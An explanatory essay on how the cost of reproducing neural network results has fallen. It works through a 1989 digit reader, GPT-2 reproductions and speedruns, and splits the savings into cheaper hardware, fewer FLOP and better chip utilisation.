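# The falling cost of reproducing neural network results, and the lag between frontier and routine capabilities

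## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. The first team to get a network to do something new, such as reading handwriting or writing passable paragraphs, usually spends a lot on computing, data and people's time. Later teams pay less for the same result because chips get cheaper, software improves and researchers publish better training methods. How fast the cost falls affects who can use a capability, including one that could do harm, and how soon.

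People often describe the falling cost of reproducing neural network results by saying that one computer science student can now do in a week what the research community achieved years earlier. The saying has no known author. The closest attributed remark is from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, who said in an interview for Stanford University's *Stanford's Robot Makers* (2019) that he regularly saw high school students do work that would have won a best-paper award at an academic conference ten years before. This was a teacher's impression, and he named no papers or students. The claim about the student's week is just as vague. Testing it requires first settling what counts as doing the same thing, what the student may use, and how much computing the student may buy.

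### Training and computation

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic in which adjustable numbers, the parameters, multiply and add up the inputs. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves them in a loop. The software feeds a batch of examples from the training data through the network and calculates the loss, a single number for how far the answers lie from the right ones. A language model, for instance, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. That comes to 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for nine tenths. The software then works out how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

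new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the loss

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back and score the finished network on those. A later team tries to match this test score, which might be the share of photographs the network labels correctly.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A common rule of thumb, which *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also applies, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters takes 20 billion tokens and 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

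Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, convert FLOP into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Most training is done on chips called GPUs, and utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the main phase of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On their reference chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the billion-parameter model takes about 112 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation and costs $225 at $2 an hour. The cost falls to $144 with the highest utilisation and lowest price, and rises to $674 with the lowest utilisation and highest price, so estimates of the same run can differ almost fivefold within these ranges.

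### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Reproducing a result can mean reaching the same score by whatever method works best today. It can also mean repeating the original method, with the same network design, data and settings, to check the published score. Or it can mean redoing the research, starting from what people knew at the time and rediscovering the method.

Technical definitions of "reproducibility" conflict. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose definitions appear in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), uses "reproducibility" when a different team gets the result with the same experimental setup and "replicability" when the setup differs. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes an opposite definition by Drummond, in which reproducibility requires changes and replicability avoids them. The claim about the student concerns what the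 student can achieve, so unless otherwise stated, "reproduction" here means reaching the original result's score on the same or an equivalent test by any method.

This is usually the cheapest of the three, since the student can use every improvement made since the original. Repeating the old method gives up those improvements and adds the work of reconstructing what was done. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) adopts a scheme whose lowest grade covers experiments shared only as a written description, and anyone who repeats one has to guess the missing settings.

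However, matching a score can mean repeating a mistake, because the original test may have been faulty. Teaching on Testbeds' *Reproducibility*, a collection of course materials with a contact at New York University, includes an example. Shaivi Malik repeated a study that had predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus with 95.5% accuracy. In the original study, information had leaked between the training and test data, and without the leak the accuracy was much lower.

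Redoing the research costs far more than matching the score because a team working on something new must also pay for experiments that fail. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference for Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. It uses Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs for the most innovative parts and its overall figures for the underlying language model. The full development of that language model, a familiar kind of component, took about 6.5 times as much computation as its final training. For the main speech model, which had little precedent, the multiple was about 40.

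A follower can skip much of this search. Denain and Wu list several ways: reading publications, hearing rumours, training on data from the leader's model, studying how that model behaves, or knowing that the thing is possible. If followers do save this way, they should spend a larger share of their computing on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu checked this in company accounts and found that it held for one of the two followers they examined but not the other. This is a weak test of the student's position, because those companies were developing new products, while the student has one known target.

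### The parts of a result's cost

The cost of a new result has four parts: the final training run, which produces the finished model; the failed and exploratory runs before it; the data; and people's time. Published cost figures usually cover only the final run.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure is credible for what it covers, because the general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of that size. But DeepSeek explicitly excluded the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or change one ingredient to see what it contributes.

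From one model to the next, compute for the final training run can fall while total development compute rises. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final run, and judges that OpenAI probably used more compute overall to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

Better accounts of the full cost have appeared since. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Denain and Wu used estimates of OpenAI's spending based on press reports, and the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

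| Developer or model | Final runs as a share of development computing | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | dollars | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | dollars | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | dollars | Denain and Wu |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours | Morrison and colleagues |
| Moshi, without its underlying language model | under 4% | GPU-hours | López-Rauhut and colleagues |

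The company rows have wide error margins and include research that never led to a released model. Still, all five rows imply a total more than four times the final run, which is above the range of 1.2 to 4 times that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had assumed from older projects. Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of training stages. Their earlier models had essentially one stage to tune, and development took about half the computation. Olmo 3 had at least six stages, each with its own settings and failures.

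Data is harder to price. Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring it. Olmo 3's developers used another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different type of chip, to generate artificial training text, and the share in the table excludes those hours. A student who downloads a public dataset doesn't pay to collect or label it.

Staff account for a large and often overlooked share of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers and engineers, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while energy made up 2% to 6%. Comparing a student's cloud bill with a laboratory's total budget therefore exaggerates the fall in cost, because it leaves out the student's own labour. A fair comparison uses either the cost of the final training run for both or the total development cost for both.

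### The student-week test

Testing the claim requires precise terms. In the student-week test, one computer science student tries to reproduce a result in a week on a stated compute budget. A reasonable version uses a student who can program and has passed an ordinary machine learning course but has never worked on the problem. The student works 40 hours over seven days, while the computer may run day and night. Failed runs count against the budget. One GPU running all week provides 168 GPU-hours and costs $336 at $2 an hour. That is enough to train the billion-parameter model above once but not twice. Training DeepSeek-V3 on one GPU would take about 16,600 weeks.

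Some universities already set similar exercises. In Adam Mickiewicz University's *Group Research Project*, teams of three to five students choose from 24 well-known papers and try to come within 10% of the published numbers. They work on a laptop, and no training run may last longer than four hours. The course allows about 100 person-hours, including the report and slides, or two and a half working weeks for one person. It rules out training large models such as GPT-2 from scratch, although GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has become a popular model to retrain cheaply on rented machines. For some papers, the course also substitutes an easier task. Instead of reproducing the translation system in a 2014 paper, for example, students build a network that reverses strings of characters, which teaches the method but does not reproduce the result. In a deep learning course at Northeastern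 University, described in *Project Planning* (Hand, 2024), students may not consult the original code but need not match the original score. A student can therefore get a good grade in either course without meeting the standard of the student-week test.

Suppose that in 2016 a team of ten built the first network to name 200 bird species from photographs with 85% accuracy, and that a student with $300 tries to match it in 2026. The most important condition is what the student may download.

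- **Training from scratch.** The student starts from random parameters and uses only the original photographs. Each full run costs $100, so there are three attempts. The best reaches 81%, and the student fails.
- **With a pretrained model.** The student downloads a network that someone else has trained on millions of general photographs and adjusts it slightly on the bird pictures, a step known as fine-tuning. It reaches 90% within an hour, for less than $2.
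- **With an AI agent.** The student again starts from random parameters but hands the work to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. The agent costs $100, finds better settings in small trials and reaches 86% with the remaining $200. The student has worked six hours.

If a student working alone from scratch would first pass in 2029, the delay since the original is 13 years. With the agent, it is at most ten. With a suitable pretrained model, it might have been three, had one been available in 2019. Each of these could be a correct answer to how far students trail researchers, but they measure different things. Downloading a pretrained model shifts most of the cost to whoever trained it, while using the agent replaces skill and hours. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents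 repeat known improvements to GPT-2 training.

Bird recognition has also become easier. In the mid-2010s it was hard enough that the web comic XKCD joked about it. *Is it a bird?*, a lesson from the free fast.ai course, now takes learners through the task in a few minutes at no cost, but the network they fine-tune was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Willison (2025) built a web tool of the same name without training a model, by running a downloaded OpenAI model in the browser. Adam Mickiewicz University lets students use pretrained models only where the original paper used them. That is a sensible default for the student-week test too, because the reproduction and the original work then have the same starting point.

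### Reproduction lag and availability lag

The reproduction lag is the time from a result's first appearance until it passes the student-week test. People often confuse it with the availability lag, which is the time from when the best closed model reaches some level of performance until an open-weight model reaches it. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the parameters private, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

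DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the two can differ. DeepSeek published the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware could run the model, but no student could have trained it in a week on a small budget. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the wait for wide availability of new frontier capabilities at less than a year, but that figure concerns downloads, so it doesn't support the claim about the student. The availability lag also depends on a few well-funded companies continuing to publish their parameters. If they stopped, the lag would lengthen immediately, but the cost of training a model from scratch would not change.

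The frontier is the best result anyone has achieved at a given date, and the public frontier leaves out models that developers keep internal. Outsiders can usually date only the public frontier, so they underestimate the availability lag whenever a laboratory has held a model back before release. A routine capability is a result that a person with ordinary training, public tools and a small budget can obtain. A published model can make a capability routine years before a student could train an equivalent model.

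## What landmark results cost then and what they cost to repeat now

Good records exist for repetitions of two results, a 1989 digit reader and GPT-2. The running time for the digit reader and the price of renting hardware for GPT-2 both fell greatly. Because one record measures time and the other measures price, annual rates calculated from them are not directly comparable.

### The 1989 digit reader

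In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. It was one of the first practical uses of a network that learned its whole task from examples. The network had 9,760 parameters, and the training set held 7,291 greyscale images, each 16 pixels square. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, with 23 passes over the images. The network misread 5.0% of the test digits.

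Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, repeated the experiment in 2022. The same 23 passes through the training data took about 90 seconds on a laptop's CPU, about 2,900 times faster than the original three days.

The original images had apparently disappeared, so Karpathy made a substitute from MNIST, a later and larger collection of handwritten digits. He shrank its images to 16 pixels square and randomly drew as many training and test examples as the original dataset had. The formula for the random starting parameters also seemed to have lost symbols in the surviving PDF, and LeCun and colleagues had declined to describe how they connected one layer to the next. Karpathy guessed at both and replaced their training algorithm with a simpler one.

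The new network misread 4.1% of its test digits, compared with 5.0% in 1989, but did worse on its training digits, misreading 0.62% compared with 0.14%. The original digits are lost, so the new network was tested on different ones, which may have been easier or harder.

Karpathy then kept the network almost the same size and added methods that researchers had developed or popularised since 1989, one after another:

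| Method, each row adding to the one above | Passes over the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, as far as Karpathy could reconstruct it | 23 | 4.09% |
| A loss designed for choosing among categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a newer training algorithm | 23 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) and simpler units | 80 | 1.59% |

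The number of misread test digits fell by about 60%, from 82 to 32. The extra passes made training almost four times as long, so LeCun's team would have needed nearly 12 days to get the same improvement on their workstation. Training on more data, about 50,000 images, also lowered the error, to 2.74% with the old method and 1.25% with the new methods added. By then Karpathy was running out of easy improvements and expected further gains to need a larger network, and so a bigger computer.

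Karpathy achieved the 2,880-fold speed-up without trying hard to make the code fast. The code ran more slowly on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, than on the laptop, because the network was tiny and the program fed it one image at a time. Karpathy guessed that processing all the images together would bring another hundredfold speed-up.

The 33 years between the two experiments are only an upper limit on the reproduction lag, because a student could have trained a digit reader of this quality long before Karpathy did.

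### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, for most of that year because of worries about misuse. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) gives the usual estimate of that version's training cost, $43,000, based on renting 32 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The estimate covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or staff.

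It may also be four times too high. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Karpathy that refers to 32 TPU v3 "chips" at $8 an hour each. Google rented these chips out in boards of four, and $8 was the hourly price of a whole board. The two readings give:

- 32 boards × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008
- 32 chips = 8 boards, and 8 × 168 hours × $8 = $10,752

3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives an hourly cost of $256 for the 2019 run. This doesn't settle whether the run used 32 boards or 32 chips, because the figure fits 32 boards but could also come from multiplying 32 chips by the board price.

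A better check is the cost of a model of the same size that Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues trained that year. In *OpenGPT-2*, they valued the cloud computing for it at about $50,000. This is not proof, because they may have used their machines less efficiently than OpenAI did, but it makes $43,000 more plausible than $11,000.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, tried to reproduce GPT-2 using computing donated by Google. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they assembled their own by following links that Reddit users had voted up, as OpenAI had done. They could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its text, and they could not reach the GPT-2 researchers. Their model predicted text about as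 well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They released it before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had made a similar attempt a few months earlier and described it in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Leahy had never used TPUs or this type of network. The project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of Leahy's own money, which paid for preparing the data and testing the code. For the main run, Google lent a machine with 512 TPU cores, or 64 eight-core boards, for about a week. At $8 per board-hour, that would have cost about $86,000.

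Leahy used a different training algorithm because the standard one needed more memory than the machine had. Leahy also guessed how OpenAI had joined its documents. Leahy's account lists these differences but gives no test scores, so it doesn't show that the model was as good as GPT-2.

In 2019, three students who were new to language models could do the technical work, though Leahy needed far more than a week. They could not have afforded the computing without Google's donation.

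### GPT-2 from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Karpathy trained a model with 1,558 million parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, in 24 hours on one rented machine with eight H100 GPUs. The run cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), which works out to $28 an hour. Karpathy warned that the software still needed tuning and that the evaluations were not comprehensive, so the run is weaker evidence that the model matched GPT-2 in all respects than that one person could train a model of that size at that price.

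This run is easy to confuse with a much smaller one from the same year. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Karpathy trained the smallest GPT-2, which has about a twelfth as many parameters.

Karpathy's next project, nanochat, is a compact public program for training and talking to a small language model. When it came out in October 2025, Willison reported in *nanochat* that 12 hours of training on an eight-GPU machine, at about $24 an hour ($288 in total), produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy had cut the time to 3.04 hours, or $73.

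The nanochat project now runs a public contest to beat GPT-2 in the shortest time on eight H100s. The target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests on which random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 1. Researchers introduced CORE in 2024, so the score comes from later tests of the parameters OpenAI published.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* documents the records up to 9 March 2026. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary from June, lists one more, a time of 1.65 hours on 14 March, and Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* adds its score. The prices below multiply each time by the machine's hourly rate.

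| Date | Hours × price per hour | Cost | CORE score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 × $256 | $43,008 | 0.2565 | Karpathy |
| July 2024 | 24 × $28 | $672 | none given | Best of AI |
| October 2025 | 12 × $24 | $288 | slightly above GPT-2 | Willison |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 × $24 | $73 | 0.2585 | nanochat |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 × $24 | $66 | 0.2602 | nanochat |
| 3 March 2026 | 2.02 × $24 | $48 | 0.2571 (average of 7 runs) | nanochat |
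| 9 March 2026 | 1.80 × $24 | $43 | 0.2690 (average of 5 runs) | nanochat |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 × $24 | $40 | 0.2626 | RepoPilot, Apidog |

Most other quoted prices refer to different dates or rental terms. The project's own introduction, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), gives a price of $48 for a two-hour run, or about $15 on a spot instance, which is spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at any moment. The $100 in the project's slogan paid for about four hours of training, which produced a model that could hold a simple conversation but did not yet match GPT-2.

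The savings come from better hardware, software, training methods and data. The last two records also used improvements that an AI agent found by experimenting on smaller models.

### How close the cheap models come to GPT-2

Some of these records beat GPT-2 by less than the normal variation between runs. Before the 3 March record, Karpathy ran the same command seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, three of them below GPT-2's. The average was 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, with an uncertainty of about 0.002 given the spread of the scores.

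The $73 result from January comes from a single run that beat the target by 0.002, so an identical run could well have missed it. The 9 March record is more reliable because its five runs averaged 0.2690, beating the target by more than 0.012, at a cost of $43, almost exactly a thousandth of the 2019 estimate.

Because the CORE score is an average over 22 tests, a model may beat GPT-2's score and still do worse than GPT-2 on some of them.

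A separate contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, shows how poorly a single score can come to represent the original result. Entrants train a model until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, about the level of the smallest GPT-2, again on eight H100s. Brunborg (2026) reports in *N-gram hinted language modeling* that the time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds, over nearly 100 records, and that Brunborg's own entry in October 2026 cut it to 6.7 seconds. At $24 an hour, the first of these runs would cost $18 and the last about 4.5 cents.

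Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often come next. The network receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints work extremely well on text that also appears in the table. On a set of passages that included lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss started between 3.4 and 4.6 and fell below 0.2, although Brunborg attributes most of the overall gain to more ordinary phrases.

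This is a reasonable way to predict text, but GPT-2 had no such table. A model that relies on one could reach the same loss and still do worse on questions whose answers it cannot look up. The contest measures only the loss, so its record times are a weaker guide to the cost of reproducing GPT-2's abilities than the nanochat prices are.

### What the student would pay

The January nanochat run took 3.04 hours on eight GPUs, or 24.3 GPU-hours. According to Karpathy's *nanochat*, the same program gives nearly identical results on one GPU but takes eight times as long, about a day. A student with one GPU could therefore make six full attempts in a week. The student would also need little skill, since one published script downloads the data and trains the model, and a separate command starts a chat page. GPT-2 therefore now passes the student-week test, at least by the CORE score.

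The price covers only the successful run, not setting up the machine or any of the experiments that led to the recipe. The contest clock also stops for evaluation and logging. An online commenter, StartledWatermelon, raised a similar objection to Karpathy's $672 run, saying that it in effect priced an expert's time at zero and reproduced the model without repeating the research behind it. The commenter guessed that talent had cost OpenAI at least ten times as much as the training run, but offered no figures.

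The fall from $43,000 to $73 covers only the final training runs. A student who only wants the result can use the published recipe, but nobody has measured how far the total cost of developing a model like GPT-2 has fallen.

Hugo Vergnes, working alone in the evenings, trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters from scratch for $998, about one and a half times what Karpathy paid in 2024 to train a model of GPT-2's size. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) reports that the run took 43 hours on eight rented B200 GPUs, a newer type than the H100, at about $23 an hour for the machine. The model's CORE score of 0.384 is well above GPT-2's 0.2565.

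### ImageNet in 2018 and AlphaGo in 2026

Small teams sometimes catch up with a large company in months. One task in DAWNBench, a contest Stanford University ran in 2018, was to train a network on ImageNet until the right label was among its five best guesses for 93% of images. Google's fastest entry that spring took about 30 minutes on the company's own TPUs.

In August a team from fast.ai did it in 18 minutes on 16 machines rented from Amazon, each with eight GPUs. The team was Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, Andrew Shaw, a former student of its free course, and Yaroslav Bulatov, an outside researcher.

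"Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes" (fast.ai, 2018) reports a training cost of about $40. The run used 16 Amazon machines for 0.3 hours, or 4.8 machine-hours, so each machine-hour cost roughly $8.30. Amazon's list price was about three times that, which suggests that the team used discounted spare capacity. At the list price, the run would have cost nearly $120.

Even $120 was within a student's means. The result shows what a small, skilled team could do with rented machines, but the two entries were only months apart, so they can't be used to estimate how fast costs fell. Google's entry was itself a fast repeat of an older result, since an earlier network had already reached 93%.

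Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, reportedly spent a few thousand dollars in 2026 to rebuild AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Calculating an annual rate of cost decline would require the price of the original training, which DeepMind never published, and evidence that the two programs play equally well. Without those, the figure shows only that a well-off hobbyist could afford a rebuild.

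### Annual rates

To turn a fall in cost into an annual rate, divide the old figure by the new one and take the root for the number of years:

annual factor = (old ÷ new)^(1 ÷ years)

The cost of training GPT-2 fell from $43,000 to $73 over seven years, a factor of about 589. On average, it fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so each year's cost was about 40% of the previous year's. The digit reader's training time fell from three days to 90 seconds over 33 years, a factor of 2,880, or about 1.27 a year on average.

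| Result and period | What fell | Old | New | Years | Total factor | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, 1989–2022 | running time | 3 days | 90 seconds | 33 | 2,880 | 1.27 |
| GPT-2, 2019–January 2026 | rental price | $43,008 | $73 | 7 | 589 | 2.5 |
| The same, if OpenAI used 32 chips | rental price | $10,752 | $73 | 7 | 147 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, 2019–July 2024 | rental price | $43,008 | $672 | 5.4 | 64 | 2.2 |
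| GPT-2, July 2024–January 2026 | rental price | $672 | $73 | 1.55 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, May 2024–October 2026 | time on the same type of machine | 45 minutes | 6.7 seconds | 2.4 | 403 | 12 |

The uncertainty about chips and boards has little effect on the annual rate. A fourfold change in the starting price moves the rate only from 2.5 to 2.0, because the error is spread over seven years.

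The choice of period matters more. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell by a factor of 2.2 a year until July 2024 and 4.2 a year afterwards. Technology may have improved faster in the second period, but people also began trying harder. Karpathy set out to get below $100, and then a public contest rewarded every minute saved. Much of the knowledge behind the later savings may have existed in 2024 without anyone applying it to this target. The steepest fall is in the speedrun, which has had the most competitors and the narrowest target.

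The digit reader's figure leaves out the price of the machines, so the first two rows don't show that costs now fall twice as fast as they did in LeCun's day. If, for illustration, the workstation had cost 20 times as much as the laptop, the cost would have fallen 57,600-fold, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Karpathy's hundredfold speed-up, had it worked, would have raised the yearly factor for running time alone from 1.27 to 1.46.

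The two repetitions also differed in method and aim. Karpathy timed the digit reader using a method close to the 1989 original. He used modern methods to reduce its errors, which made training longer. For GPT-2, the aim was to reach a fixed score by any means, so every improvement in method went toward lowering the price. A fair comparison would require training a digit reader to 5% error as cheaply as possible with today's methods.

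Finally, the table contains only results that someone chose to repeat. These tend to be famous, small enough for one person to attempt, and documented well enough to copy. People are also more likely to publish a repeat if it was impressively cheap. The headline of 3DTested's article on the $672 run compares it with a cost of $100 million for GPT-4, a model whose design and training data OpenAI has never published. GPT-4 is not in the table because no one has trained an equivalent on a student's budget. Leaving out results that are still expensive to repeat makes the average cost reduction look larger.

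## How much of the saving comes from hardware and software

The price of a training run depends on how much arithmetic it needs, how busy the software keeps the chips, and what arithmetic would cost on chips that never sat idle. The cost formula given earlier can be rearranged to show each of these as one term:

price of a run = FLOP needed ÷ utilisation × price per FLOP at peak speed

The number of FLOP needed depends on the model's size and how many tokens it trains on, so better training methods and data reduce that number. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, depends mostly on software. The price per FLOP at peak speed is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of operations it could perform in an hour at that speed. It falls when manufacturers make better chips or when rents drop.

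The TPU boards of 2019, for example, rented for $8 an hour and could perform at most 420 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP cost $5.29. At 50% utilisation, the same work took twice as long and cost $10.58.

The terms multiply, so halving the FLOP needed, doubling utilisation and halving the price per FLOP would together cut the bill to an eighth.

### Splitting the fall from $50,000 to $672

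In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach breaks down the fall in GPT-2's training cost from 2019 to Karpathy's $672 run in July 2024. He starts from $50,000, the top of his range for the 2019 cost, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 74.

- **Cheaper hardware: about 10 times.** Gundlach compares the TPU board with an H100 that rented for $3.44 an hour in 2024 and takes the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Per dollar, the H100 offers about 11 times as many operations, which he rounds to 10.
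- **Fewer FLOP: about 3 times.** OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens by going over the same text some ten times. Karpathy matched its score on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of better-chosen text.
- **Everything else: about 2.25 times.** This is what remains after dividing the total by the first two factors. Gundlach attributes it to better utilisation and other gains that don't change the number of FLOP.

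The three rounded factors multiply to only 67.5. They match the total if the hardware factor is 11 instead of 10.

Gundlach did not measure utilisation in either run, so the last factor is a remainder that includes any errors in the other figures. He warns that the prices and the number of passes over the text, which OpenAI never published, could easily be off by a factor of four. In its database, which Gundlach quotes, Epoch AI mentions papers that give 12, 20 or 100 passes and considers 12 the most credible. The table below recalculates the remainder with other plausible inputs, using 11 for hardware except where a different value is shown.

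| Change to Gundlach's inputs | Remaining factor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 2019 price of $43,008 instead of $50,000 | 1.9 |
| 20 passes over the text instead of 10 | 1.1 |
| Both of the above | 0.97 |
| 2019 price of $10,752 (32 TPU chips instead of 32 boards) | 0.5 |
| H100 peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second | 4.5 |

A factor below 1 would mean that Karpathy's run used its chips less well than OpenAI's had five years earlier. Gundlach calls such a result nonsensical and rejects 20 passes for that reason.

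The last row corrects the figure for 2024. NVIDIA's peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second applies only when half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, and the H100's peak is then about 989 trillion, the figure that Denain and Wu use for their reference chip. The correction halves the hardware saving to a factor of about 5.5 and doubles the remainder. With 20 passes, the remainder would then be about 2.3, so Gundlach's objection to 20 passes would no longer apply.

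### Calculating utilisation directly

Estimating each run's utilisation provides a check on the remainder. Suppose that both models had 1.558 billion parameters and that OpenAI used 32 boards for 168 hours. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training on 100 billion tokens required 9.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The boards could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 11.5%. Karpathy's eight H100s could have performed 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 24 hours. Training on 30 billion tokens took 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so utilisation was 41%.

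| Term | 2019 | July 2024 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 times |
| Utilisation | 11.5% | 41% | 3.6 times |
| Price per 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak speed | $5.29 | $0.98 | 5.4 times |
| Price of the run | $43,008 | $672 | 64 times |

Hardware is still the largest of the three savings on these figures, but it is only about half as large as in Gundlach's split, and better use of the chips matters more than it does there.

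The 2019 column is much less certain. If OpenAI used 32 chips, or eight boards, utilisation was 46%, slightly higher than in 2024. Figures from other training runs make this unlikely. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* collects several:

| Run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
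| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

If OpenAI used eight boards and made 10 passes over the text, its utilisation in 2019 would have matched what Google achieved with PaLM three years later. With 20 passes, it would have been above 90%, far higher than in any of these runs. With 32 boards, 20 passes give a plausible 23%. The 32-board reading therefore fits better, as it also did in the comparison with the price of Gokaslan and Cohen's copy. It implies that better utilisation cut the cost by a factor of about 1.8 if there were 20 passes, or 3.6 if there were 10.

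### What keeps a chip busy

A modern GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its memory. When utilisation is low, the arithmetic units are usually waiting for data, instructions or other chips. Karpathy's digit reader, which ran more slowly on a data-centre GPU than on a laptop, was an extreme case.

One remedy is lower-precision arithmetic. PyTorch, the standard software for building networks, stores each number in 32 bits by default, but some training code uses 16 or even 8. In notes on the speedrun's code, damek explains that 8-bit numbers take less memory and can be faster to compute with on chips such as the H100. Lower precision increases rounding error, which can spoil training, so programmers scale the numbers and keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

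Another remedy is to fuse operations. Suppose a network multiplies two tables of numbers, adds a third and sets all negative results to zero. Simple code does this in three steps, and after each one the GPU writes the whole table to memory and reads it back. A fused program does all three steps while the numbers are still in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The number of FLOP stays the same, but the GPU spends less time waiting for data.

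FlashAttention applies this idea to attention, the part of a language model that computes how relevant each token is to the others. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, a simple program fills a table of about a million scores many times in every layer, and stores each table in the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention computes the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on what has made language models cheaper to train, reports that the first version of FlashAttention made some training runs three times as fast and helped others less.

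Training on several chips also causes delays, because the chips have to exchange their corrections to the parameters. Programmers reduce these delays by sending one batch of corrections while the chips calculate the next.

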